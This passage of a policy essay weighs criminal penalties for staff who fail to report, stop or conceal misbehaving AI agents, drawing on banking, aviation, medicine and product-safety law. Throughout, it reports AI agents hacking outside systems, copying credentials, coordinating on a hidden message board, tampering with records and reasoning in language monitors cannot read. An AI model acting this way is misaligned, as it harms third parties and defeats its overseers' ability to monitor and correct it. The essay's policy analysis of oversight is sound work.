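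Such prosecutions are also rare and slow. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972, but the first criminal case against a company for late reporting came in 2021. Loh and Chu were the first individuals to be tried for it, and they were sentenced more than twelve years after the companies' first report. *When Silence Speaks* (Falvey, Marquez and McMeel, 2025) describes a more recent case against only a company, in which Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of about 33,570 air conditioners linked to several fires and a death, pleaded guilty. In April 2026, a court fined it $8 million and ordered it to pay $395,786 to victims (Peters & Peters, *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report*, 2026). The company was already defunct when it pleaded guilty, so the fine may never be paid in full, which is one practical argument for being able to prosecute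 individuals.

### The Hide No Harm Act

Congress could create a single offence that covers every industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed this in the Hide No Harm Act in 2014, after the General Motors scandal, and has reintroduced it since. The bill would apply to a "responsible corporate officer" who knows that a product or business practice poses a serious danger of death or injury. The officer would have to tell a federal agency within 24 hours, and then warn employees and other people at risk. An officer who knowingly failed to do so could face up to five years in prison.

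The bill has never come close to becoming law. It has stalled in committee, so no floor debate records the objections that stopped it. Its breadth probably didn't help, because a reporting duty that covers every product and business practice, rather than only cars, gives nearly every industry a reason to lobby against it. Its sponsors were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate for most of the decade after it first appeared. In those years, critics in both parties were also complaining that there were too many federal crimes and that many required too little proof of intent. That complaint has less force here because the bill requires actual knowledge, but "serious danger" is vague enough to worry a cautious executive.

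California has had a similar law since 1991. Section 387 of its Penal Code requires a manager who knows of a "serious concealed danger" to tell the state's workplace safety regulator and warn employees within 15 days, or immediately if someone is at imminent risk of great bodily harm or death. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of three years. The law also applies to managers at AI companies in the state, but only when there is a danger of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to something harmful, so it would not normally cover an agent that copies passwords.

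An offence limited to AI agents would have fewer opponents than the Hide No Harm Act and could define the danger more precisely. It would not need to cover every way a business might hurt someone.

### What would carry over to AI agents

The consumer product trigger would work well for AI agents because it depends on what a company has learned, not on whether anyone has been hurt. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report in early July 2026, when responders found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. California's AI law focuses on deaths and catastrophic risk, so it may not have required a report even after the break-in at Hugging Face.

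The nuclear rules on passing information upwards would be useful too. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident apparently didn't know about the message board that other staff had already found. Companies could be required to name an officer in advance, and staff to tell that officer within a few days. Leaders would then be more likely to learn what their staff know. The engineer could meet her duty with one message, without having to decide what the federal government needs to hear.

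Excusing people who know that the regulator has already been informed also makes sense for AI, because forty people might read the same alert and the regulator would need only one report.

The deadlines would need to be much shorter. An on-call team at OpenAI looked into an alert on Saturday 27 June. The ten working days that the CPSC allows for an investigation would have run until about 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face. The sixty days in the nuclear rules would have run until late August.

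Knowledge would also be harder to prove, because an agent may misbehave in one run and behave perfectly in the next. Many of the OpenAI agents that used the message board never joined the attack. An engineer who repeats a test and sees nothing wrong has some reason to think that the first alert was a fluke. A dehumidifier's defect doesn't come and go in this way. Gree USA could test machines from its warehouse and find that they burned, and the plastic either met the UL standard or didn't. The difference is one of degree, since Gree Zhuhai's engineers also said that they couldn't reproduce the reported fire. But they had found the faulty plastic, and an agent has no comparable part that engineers could remove and test.

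An AI agent's misbehaviour is also harder to recognise than a fire. Nobody watching Loh's video could have thought that the dehumidifier was supposed to burn. OpenAI's staff expected to see hacking because the agents were taking a hacking test, and Anthropic had set no limit on where its models could look. If a law on AI agents copied "knowing and wilful" from the consumer product law, a jury would have to decide whether an engineer recognised what she saw as misbehaviour before deciding whether she deliberately stayed silent.

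The number of incidents is also a problem. Loh had a handful of fires to consider in September 2012, whereas OpenAI's agents filled their board with tens of thousands of posts. Many breaches of an agent's limits will be as trivial as opening the wrong file, and a rule of "when in doubt, report" would overwhelm a regulator with them. CERCLA offers two solutions. The first is a fixed threshold that staff can check without judging how dangerous the event is. For an agent, that might be running code on a computer its operator doesn't control, or using a stranger's credentials. The second is a lighter rule for releases that are continuous and stable, which a company can report once and then update annually or when the quantity rises significantly. An AI company could similarly report a familiar, minor kind of misbehaviour in bulk, provided it reported any sharp increase immediately.

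The biggest difference is in what a report can achieve. Gree's dehumidifiers stayed in people's homes for years, so even a late report could lead to a recall and save lives. An agent can do most of its damage in a few hours, though a report can still help, for example by prompting a company to change stolen passwords. The person watching the agent may be able to end the run immediately, but none of the four reporting duties requires that person to stop the danger. If a legislature copied those duties for AI, the engineer could call a government hotline at 2.05 and leave the agent running without committing the offence.

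## Whether the threat of punishment produces more reports or fewer

Threatening people with punishment for staying silent usually produces more reports, though not always more useful ones. But if the mistake itself is also punishable, the threat can produce fewer, because people who report their own mistakes incriminate themselves. The best evidence comes from banking, child protection, aviation and medicine. Most of it concerns fines on organisations, or differences in who has to report, so it only indirectly shows how an engineer at an AI company would respond to the threat of prison.

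### What banks have to report

American banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Since 1996 they have also had to report any activity they find suspicious, such as a customer who keeps depositing slightly less than $10,000. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that the word "suspicious" is deliberately vague, so that criminals can't learn the rule and work around it. Wilfully breaking these rules is a federal crime, and individuals can face five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

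The UK's offence goes further and also carries up to five years in prison. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone working in a bank or other regulated business commits a crime if she knows or suspects that another person is laundering money and doesn't report it as soon as practicable. She is also guilty if she had reasonable grounds for suspicion but didn't notice them, unless her employer failed to train her. She can meet the duty by telling her firm's nominated officer. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year, and the UK's National Crime Agency receives more than 800,000 a year.

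A bank that doesn't look for money laundering will have little to report. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, run an inadequate anti-laundering programme and file inaccurate reports of large cash transactions. It agreed to pay about $1.8 billion. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored for more than six years. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

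American law makes it an offence for a bank to lack a working anti-money-laundering programme, so much of the case against TD Bank did not require proof that a particular employee knew about a particular transaction and kept quiet. The fine can reach $500,000 for each day without such a programme. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* that the Justice Department had never sought that maximum before. An AI law that punished only silence about known incidents would have no equivalent offence.

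### How a heavy fine can make reports useless

Takáts modeled what happens when the government raises the fine for missing money laundering. Banks aren't fined for reporting an honest customer, so a bank will file a report whenever filing costs less than the fine it expects for not filing. In what Takáts calls "crying wolf", banks report less and less suspicious transactions as the fine rises, and the government can't tell which reports matter because a short form doesn't convey how worried the bank was.

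An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 10 are money laundering. Checking a transaction costs the bank $1, and filing a report costs $50. The checks flag nine of the ten laundering transactions and 99 of the 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only those 108, the government can investigate them intensively, with a 74% chance of detecting each case of laundering among them. It investigates the rest very little, and its chance of detecting laundering there is 1%.

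If the fine is $100,000, the bank has good reason to stop at 108 reports. An unflagged transaction has a 1 in 892 chance of being money laundering and the government has a 1% chance of finding out, so the expected fine for not reporting it is about $1.12, much less than the $50 cost of filing. For a flagged transaction, the expected fine is about $83, so the bank reports it. If the fine is $5 million, the expected fine for even an unflagged transaction rises to about $56, and the bank reports everything.

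| Fine for missing a case | Reports filed | Genuine reports | Launderers caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.9 of 10 |
| $100,000 | 108 | 9 | 6.7 of 10 |
| $5 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 of 10 |

With 1,000 reports, the government knows no more than it would with none. It has to spread its investigators across every transaction, which gives it about a 9% chance of catching each launderer.

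Takáts recommends lower fines, or charging banks a fee for each report. He also argues that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway. Banks are then more likely to be fined for failing to report, so a smaller fine has the same effect. AI companies' logs could also make unreported cases easier to find. If investigators could find 10% of them by reading logs, a fine of about $450,000 would be enough to make the bank in the example report everything.

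An engineer who faces prison for staying silent, and who can report with a two-line email, is in much the same position as the bank facing a $5 million fine. Her employer is in a different position, because telling the government that an agent has escaped may bring investigators, bad publicity and lawsuits. An offence aimed at staff is therefore more likely to cause over-reporting than one aimed at the company. Takáts assumes that a bank can't pass on everything that made it suspicious. An AI company could attach the agent's transcript to its report, though this would help only if somebody at the regulator had time to read it.

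### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts points out that American fines and reports both rose steeply from the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This fits the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for many other reasons.

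Italian data provide a better test. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013 and compares those that regulators had inspected with similar banks that they had not. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The model predicts that the extra reports would be mostly worthless, but reports that the authorities rated high-risk rose about as much as those rated low-risk. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine, while inspections without consequences made no clear difference.

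Because the regulators didn't choose banks at random, some of the effect may reflect which banks they inspected. Gara and colleagues also grouped all disciplinary action together, so they can't show whether a large fine works better than a warning letter.

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy between 2009 and 2012, just after the country began asking banks to rely more on their own judgement. They infer that banks were filing reports on less evidence, and so were probably reporting more innocent customers but missing fewer guilty ones. However, they used totals for each province and estimated the amount of money laundering from police reports. Gara and colleagues had ratings of the banks' reports, which are more direct evidence of quality.

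Moderate penalties that regulators enforce can therefore produce more reports without making them less useful, at least in Italian banking. The Italian studies don't test penalties as severe as those in Takáts's extreme case. A prison sentence for an engineer would be closer to that case than to a reprimand for a bank.

### Who has to report child abuse

Every US state has mandated reporting laws, which require professionals who work with children, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse. Failing to report is usually a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. By 2015, 18 states and Puerto Rico had extended the duty to everyone.

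Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, studied whether these universal duties help identify physical abuse. They used records of 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013, covering 43 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Fifteen of these 45 places had a universal duty. Relative to their child populations, those 15 had neither significantly more reports nor significantly more confirmed victims than the other 30.

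Parents, relatives, neighbours and other nonprofessionals made 20% of the reports where the law required everyone to report, compared with 14% elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between the children and families, Ho and colleagues estimated that investigators confirmed about one in eight nonprofessional reports where reporting was voluntary, but fewer than one in 15 where it was compulsory.

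The comparison covers a single year, so it can't establish that the laws caused these differences, and states use different standards for confirming abuse. But an earlier study that Ho and colleagues cite followed changes between 2000 and 2010 and similarly found that, under universal duties, reports of physical abuse rose while the rate of confirmed victims did not. Neglect may be different, since other research has linked universal duties to more confirmed neglect cases. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found no overall relationship in 2019 between universal duties and the likelihood that investigators would confirm a report.

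Ho and colleagues describe Delaware as having the strictest fines for failing to report. It also had the highest rate of reports among the places with universal duties, at 124 per 10,000 children, nearly four times the overall figure. Its rate of confirmed victims was almost exactly average, at 4.1 per 10,000. One state can't prove much about the effect of penalties, but Takáts's model would predict a high rate of reports without a matching rise in confirmed victims.

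Too many reports can also delay the response to urgent ones. Pennsylvania greatly widened its reporting duty after the public learned that a former Penn State football coach had abused children for years. Raz writes in *Preventing Child Abuse* that the new rules flooded Philadelphia's hotline, leading to long waits and unanswered calls. An overloaded hotline for AI incidents might miss a call about an agent that was still inside another company's servers.

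None of this shows that duties on professionals fail. Ho and colleagues note that child deaths fell and confirmed reports rose after states introduced such duties, although much else changed over the same decades. Thirtyone:eight (2025), a British safeguarding charity, argues that a well-designed duty with a criminal penalty protects many more children. The causal evidence is thin on both sides. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a review of five decades of research, says it is unclear whether any of that research has established what effects these laws have.

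The on-call engineer is more like a paediatrician than a neighbour, because her job is to watch the agent and she is trained to interpret what she sees. The discouraging results for universal reporting duties are therefore mainly a reason not to impose the duty on every contractor or customer who might notice something odd.

### England decides against a criminal penalty

In 2022, a public inquiry recommended that England require certain people to report child sexual abuse and make it a crime if they did not. In January 2025, the home secretary indicated that the government would include a criminal penalty, according to Family Law's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward*. But the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates the duty without the criminal penalty. People who fail to report may lose the right to work with children, and their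 professional regulators can take action against them.

The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains why. The duty would apply to millions of people, many of them volunteers such as parents who help with a sports team. The government feared that some would stop volunteering or avoid the professions if a mistake could make them criminals. It thought this might drive abuse further out of sight.

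But anyone who deliberately tries to stop another person from making a required report can go to prison for up to seven years. At an AI company, a similar rule would apply to a manager who ordered the engineer to keep quiet, while her employer or a regulator would deal with the engineer's own failure to report.

The argument about volunteers is weak for AI companies, where a few well-paid employees watch the most capable agents. The worry about recruitment is more relevant, because a company that can't persuade good engineers to take on-call shifts will have worse monitoring. England also relies on a sanction with no obvious equivalent in AI, since engineers don't need a licence that a regulator could take away. Jones (2026) told Parliament in *Offences against Children* that the duty will take effect no earlier than 12 months after the Act became law, so its results won't be known for some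 time.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread this kind of information. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system but cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, promises not to use the reports in enforcement.

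The protection has limits. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was accidental and the person meets certain conditions. According to *NASA Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the person must have filed a report within ten days and must have no violations in the previous five years. Accidents and criminal offences are "wholly excluded" under the regulation quoted in NASA (2021). Airlines and pilots must also report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators, so aviation combines compulsory reporting of the worst events with protection for people who report near misses.

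The reasoning is that minor errors reveal hazards before they kill anyone, and often only the person who made the error knows about it. If she expects punishment, she will say nothing and the hazard will remain. The number of reports suggests that many people trust the system. NASA (2016) counted 92,228 in 2015 and about 1.37 million since the system began. According to the NBAA (2012), the system's director said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. These numbers don't measure how many incidents still go unreported. We also can't tell from them whether a threat of prosecution would have produced more reports, because no comparable group of American pilots faced one.

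The aviation model is harder to copy at AI companies because people who report are easier to identify. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of tens of thousands, but only three or four people may have been watching a particular agent, so removing their names would hardly disguise them. AI companies also depend less on confessions, because their logs record much of what an agent did, but that advantage disappears if nobody reads the logs, as happened for months at Anthropic.

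### The nurse who reported her error

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught promptly told the hospital what she had done, and it fired her. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of neglecting an impaired adult, and she was sentenced to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, although it had not reported the error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip.

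Many nurses concluded that honesty was dangerous. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study of nurses after the case, conveys the reaction in its title. Interviews can document fear but can't establish whether reporting fell, and there seems to be no good count of error reports before and after the verdict. Some of the fear also predated the case. Paradiso (2022) writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses already worried about being blamed for failures in the systems around them.

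Broader research on medication errors is mixed. In a survey of nurses in Jeddah, *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, between 50% and 60% agreed with not reporting an error when they feared consequences such as blame, punishment or a lawsuit. But their answers may differ from what they do after a real mistake. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier studies, found that fear of litigation led some nurses to report more errors to protect themselves, while hospitals that punished errors had poor reporting overall.

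These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the fear of being punished for an error from the fear of being punished for not reporting it. Vaught was convicted for the error, and reporting it exposed her to prosecution. A nurse who expects the same treatment has a reason to hide her mistakes, while a nurse who expects punishment for failing to document something has a reason to write it down. An offence of failing to report an AI agent's misbehaviour is meant to create the second fear, but it could easily create both.

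Suppose the engineer reads the alert at 2.04, goes back to bed, and changes her mind at six. Her report would help the company whose passwords the agent is copying, but it would also show that she had known for four hours. If the law punishes the delay and gives her no credit for coming forward, she may decide to say nothing and hope that nobody checks. Silence is riskier for her than for a nurse whose error left no record, because the log shows when the engineer opened the alert. But it doesn't show whether she understood it, and a lawyer might tell her that her own report would be the best evidence that she did.

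## The case for and against making it a crime

Evidence about how people respond to penalties can't settle whether someone deserves punishment for ignoring a misbehaving AI agent. The moral case for punishment is fairly strong when the person's job is to watch the agent, she knows it is doing serious harm, and she could easily raise the alarm. It is much weaker for everyone else. The most serious objection is that a company can avoid liability for an offence based on knowledge by monitoring its agents less.

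### Arguments for punishing silence and inaction

The moral argument for making it a crime starts from how little the law would demand. The engineer knows that an agent is inside another company's servers. She could wake a colleague with one phone call, and her only reason not to is that she would rather sleep. Someone who lets serious harm continue when she could easily prevent it has done wrong, so the state may punish her.

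The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because many wrongs aren't crimes. The argument also depends on the action being a small burden, which is true of a phone call but may not be true of ending the run. It therefore supports punishing a failure to report more strongly than it supports punishing a failure to stop, unless the harm is so obvious and severe that the burden hardly matters.

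Supporters of an offence also point out that only insiders have the information about incidents. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that at the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that nobody in government knows how many incidents there are, because companies may never disclose many of them. Even a disclosure can leave important questions unanswered. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that critics were still asking why OpenAI didn't shut the evaluation down once it had found the agents' message board. If the authorities need this information to protect people, and only insiders have it, the law has to require insiders to report it.

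That is a good argument for a duty to report, but it doesn't show that breaking the duty should be a crime. A legislature could instead reward whistleblowers or send inspectors to read the logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. A reporting duty could carry civil penalties rather than criminal ones. But inspectors need some idea of where to look, and whistleblowers have to be willing to risk their careers. The threat of prosecution would matter most where neither inspectors nor whistleblowers bring the misbehavior to light.

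Another argument for criminal penalties is that if a company can treat a fine as a small business expense, only a criminal penalty will change its behaviour. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). California's maximum penalty of $1 million is the same share of that valuation as about seven cents is of $100,000. Even the AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty of $20 million a day would take more than 190 years to add up to OpenAI's valuation.

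However, a company deciding whether to stay silent will compare the fine with what it gains from silence, which is usually far less than the company is worth. Legislatures can also raise civil fines, as the European Union did by tying them to turnover. A convicted company mostly just pays another fine. The argument works better for individuals, particularly executives, because a company can't serve a prison sentence for them.

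In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, argues that "damages only move money between two parties", while a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A criminal court can also order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme. His argument is for a corporate offence of failing to prevent harm, and it doesn't transfer easily to an individual engineer. He opposes strict criminal liability partly because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation, and the same concern applies to convicting a tired employee over an ambiguous alert.

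A civil court can also restrain a company without convicting it. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

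Finally, civil law relies largely on victims to sue, and victims may prefer a private deal. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Delangue said the company would not take legal action for now. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that it did ask OpenAI for $100 million. Prosecutors depend less on the victim's cooperation, so they can act when the victim has been paid or is afraid to complain.

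But regulators don't need it either. Slabe notes that 15 states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama then subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law. Hugging Face is also a poor example of a victim staying silent, since it announced the break-in before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible. The argument is stronger when a victim agrees to secrecy as part of a deal.

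### Arguments against

The traditional objection is that failing to help is less wrong than doing harm, and a duty to help has no obvious limit. The British politician Thomas Macaulay made the second point in his notes on a draft penal code for India in the 1830s. Freeman, in *Criminal liability and the duty to aid the distressed*, quotes his example of a surgeon who refuses to travel from Calcutta to Meerut to perform an operation. The patient will die without it, and nobody else in India can perform it. Macaulay thought hardly anyone would call the surgeon a murderer. A law that punished him would have to specify how far he must travel and for how many patients.

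Macaulay proposed punishing an omission only if the law already required the person to act. Suppose a river is too high to cross and a man doesn't warn a traveller, who drowns. If the man is a stranger, he has committed no crime. Macaulay would convict him of murder if the authorities had posted him there to warn people, or if the traveller had hired him as a guide. The on-call engineer is much more like the man posted at the river than the stranger, so Macaulay's rule probably wouldn't protect her, though it would protect a colleague who happened to see the alert.

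Freeman thinks Macaulay's rule describes the existing law without justifying it, because the lack of a legal duty is no reason not to create one. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, went further in *Harm to Others* (1984) and argued for punishing anyone who fails to make an easy rescue. Henberg explains in *Taming the Beast* that Feinberg had to answer the claim that a rescue is a gift that nobody is entitled to. Feinberg replied that $100 from a stranger leaves you better off, while a rescue only returns you to where you were. Stopping an agent likewise leaves the other company no better off than if the agent had never got in.

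Henberg considers it harder to show that a victim has a right to a stranger's help. The difficulty is smaller here because the engineer's employer created the danger and pays her to watch for it. But according to *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), Feinberg's conclusion concerned a stranger in serious peril, and stolen passwords rarely put anyone in serious peril. Ashworth would also make the duty depend partly on how serious the harm could be.

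Melkevik (*Against Samaritan Laws*, 2018) observes that in most common-law countries a person may walk away from a crime in progress even when stepping in would be safe. A legislature can keep this freedom for the general public and still limit it for people who accept a particular job.

Another objection is that criminal law should be a last resort. Husak argues in *Overcriminalization* that an offence should directly advance a substantial state interest and reach no further than necessary, although his doubts about the act requirement might seem to favour new omission offences. Congress hasn't yet imposed a civil duty to report AI incidents, and California's law is less than a year old, so it is too early to say that milder measures have failed.

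Civil claims may also become easier to win. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told eNCA that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that later companies would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. The best reply to the last-resort principle is that an agent might shut down a hospital before milder measures are seen to fail. This justifies acting soon, but doesn't show that the first step must be a criminal law. The principle is also a weak objection to making concealment a crime, since lying to federal investigators already is one.

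Junior staff might take the blame for decisions made above them. The person on call sees the alert first, and the log records when she opened it, so she is the easiest person to prosecute. But someone else decided how many people worked the night shift and whether anyone would lose their job for halting a valuable run. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some staff did speak up, and the problem was how their bosses responded.

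A legislature could meet much of this objection by ending the engineer's duty once she tells a superior, who would then know about the problem and have to act. A legal duty might even help her, because a manager would find it harder to tell her to ignore an alert if she could reply that ignoring it is a crime. It would help less if the law also required her to stop the agent, because telling a superior would then no longer be enough to fulfil her duty.

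Safety staff might also avoid the jobs that give them this knowledge. An engineer who reads agents' transcripts would take on a legal risk that she could avoid by moving to another job at the same company, such as building a billing page. Over time, the people best able to recognise misbehaviour might move to other work. There is no direct evidence of this at AI companies. Banks in Britain still find people to receive internal reports of suspected money laundering, although those people can go to prison for not passing them on. But they mostly decide whether to forward a report, and an engineer who must decide in minutes whether to end a run takes a much greater risk. The objection therefore applies mainly to an offence of failing to stop misbehaviour.

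### Why punishing knowledge rewards not looking

An offence of knowingly failing to report applies only to people who know about the misbehaviour. Staff usually learn about it through monitoring, and their company decides how much to monitor. Each alert they read can become evidence against them. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by raising the threshold for alerts, deleting transcripts after a week, or discussing incidents by phone. It could also split the work between teams so that nobody sees the whole pattern.

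The incidents of 2026 show how unfair the results could be. OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to explain what they understood because they looked into the June alert, while nobody at Anthropic would have had anything to explain because nobody there had read the transcripts. A company willing to report what it finds has much less to fear from looking, but even an honest company can't be sure that all its staff will report on time.

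An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a penalty that depends on knowledge could discourage monitoring. Suppose a company's agents break out 20 times a year. Staff learn of 18 of these incidents if the company monitors fully, and of two if it does the minimum. They report one in ten of the incidents they know about late or not at all, and each mishandled incident costs the company $10 million in fines, legal fees and disruption. Full monitoring costs an extra $4 million a year. The company can then expect to pay $22 million a year with full monitoring, compared with $2 million if it does the minimum.

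The table shows what happens when a legislature adds another rule to the offence. The fine for poor monitoring is $100 million, and the regulator has a one in four chance of noticing poor monitoring. Under strict liability, the company pays for any damage its agents do, however careful it was. In the example, an incident does $3 million of damage if staff miss it and none if they notice.

| Rule | Yearly cost with full monitoring | Yearly cost with minimal monitoring |
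|---|---|---|
| Knowledge offence alone | $22 million | $2 million |
| With a fine for poor monitoring | $22 million | $27 million |
| With strict liability, if every victim claims | $28 million | $56 million |
| With strict liability, if one victim in three claims | $24 million | $20 million |

A separate duty to monitor can therefore reverse the incentive, provided the fine is large and the regulator checks. American banking law works this way, as the TD Bank case showed. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. A company could install a monitor that produces thousands of alerts and employ one person to read them. Monitoring technology may also become less effective. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that humans couldn't fully understand.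 He called training other models to interpret it "a very brittle solution".

Mandatory logs would make it harder to hide what happened. Roll Call reported that Hobbhahn recommended companies preserve agents' written reasoning. If a company must keep its transcripts for two years, an inspector can find a break-in that staff ignored, so there is less to gain from not looking. But logs only help if someone reads them, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. Logs of what agents do also don't show what people said to each other about it, and a rule requiring staff to record every conversation would be intrusive and easy to evade. The agents could also tamper with the records, as some of OpenAI's did.

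Courts can also treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge. This would help convict a manager who suspects that an agent has escaped and tells his team not to open the file. It would do little about a company that avoided knowledge more systematically, by cutting its monitoring budget a year earlier, because nobody there suspected any particular incident.

Clear deadlines and protection for people who report late would also make companies less reluctant to monitor, because staff would mishandle fewer incidents. If staff in the example mishandled only one in 100, full monitoring would cost the company $5.6 million more than minimal monitoring, instead of $20 million more. Most of that $5.6 million is the cost of the monitoring itself.

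The objection applies to negligence law too. A commenter on an online post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues that if a company studies a risk and then deploys its model anyway, the study can become evidence against it, so the company may decide not to do the study. A legislature that relied on negligence claims instead of prosecutions would still need to impose a duty to monitor.

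### How the arguments differ between silence, inaction and concealment

People who want to punish silence often have a cover-up in mind, such as the one at Uber or the alleged secrecy over the German wiki. The argument that a cover-up corrupts an investigation applies only to concealment, not to an engineer who leaves the records intact and does nothing.

| Argument | Failure to report | Failure to stop | Concealment |
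|---|---|---|---|
| Acting would have been easy | Strong, since a call costs little | Depends on what stopping would destroy | Not needed, since hiding the event is wrong in itself |
| Only insiders know | Strong | Weak, since halting an agent informs nobody | Strong |
| Fines are small and don't condemn | Mainly for executives | Mainly for executives | Strong, since the wrong is deliberate |
| Victims settle privately | Moderate | Weak | Strong if the deal hides the event |
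| Omissions are hard to bound | Moderate, if the duty covers only certain jobs | Strong | Does not apply |
| Criminal law is a last resort | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Junior staff would take the blame or leave | Moderate, if telling a superior is enough | Strong | Weak, since they need only avoid hiding anything |
| Punishing knowledge rewards not looking | Strong | Strong | Moderate, since people who never knew have nothing to hide |

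The case for criminalization is therefore strongest for concealment and weakest for failing to stop the agent, at least for employees. This is uncomfortable, because stopping the agent helps the victim most.

### What other measures would do

The best-developed alternative is strict liability in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with dynamite and pet tigers. If your neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, he has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is abnormally dangerous. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil wants tort law to play the main role, while the scholars he is answering see it as filling gaps until regulation arrives. According to Stanciuc, Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable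 care.

Strict liability deals with companies that avoid looking for misbehavior better than any fault-based rule does, because a company pays for the harm whether or not anybody knew. It also spares victims from having to prove what happened inside a lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026) says "Victims can't prove what they can't see", but it covers only catastrophic harm. For lesser harms, fault may be easier to prove than this suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault from the event itself, as it might when a self-driving car runs a red light.

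But under strict liability, a victim has to notice the harm and trace it to the company before suing. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Strict liability also gives companies a new reason to keep quiet about harm their agents cause, because victims who don't know about it can't sue. It would therefore encourage companies to prevent and stop break-ins, but it would need to be paired with a duty to report them. It would also do little about alarming incidents that cause small losses, unless the legislature allowed damages that reflect how much worse the incident could have been.

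Existing law provides only part of this. The usual English authority for strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1860s case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that courts have since narrowed it to isolated escapes from land, which makes it an uncertain basis for suing over an escaped agent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety, but *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that legislators would have to change the law first. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, however, argues that norms for AI are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes this.

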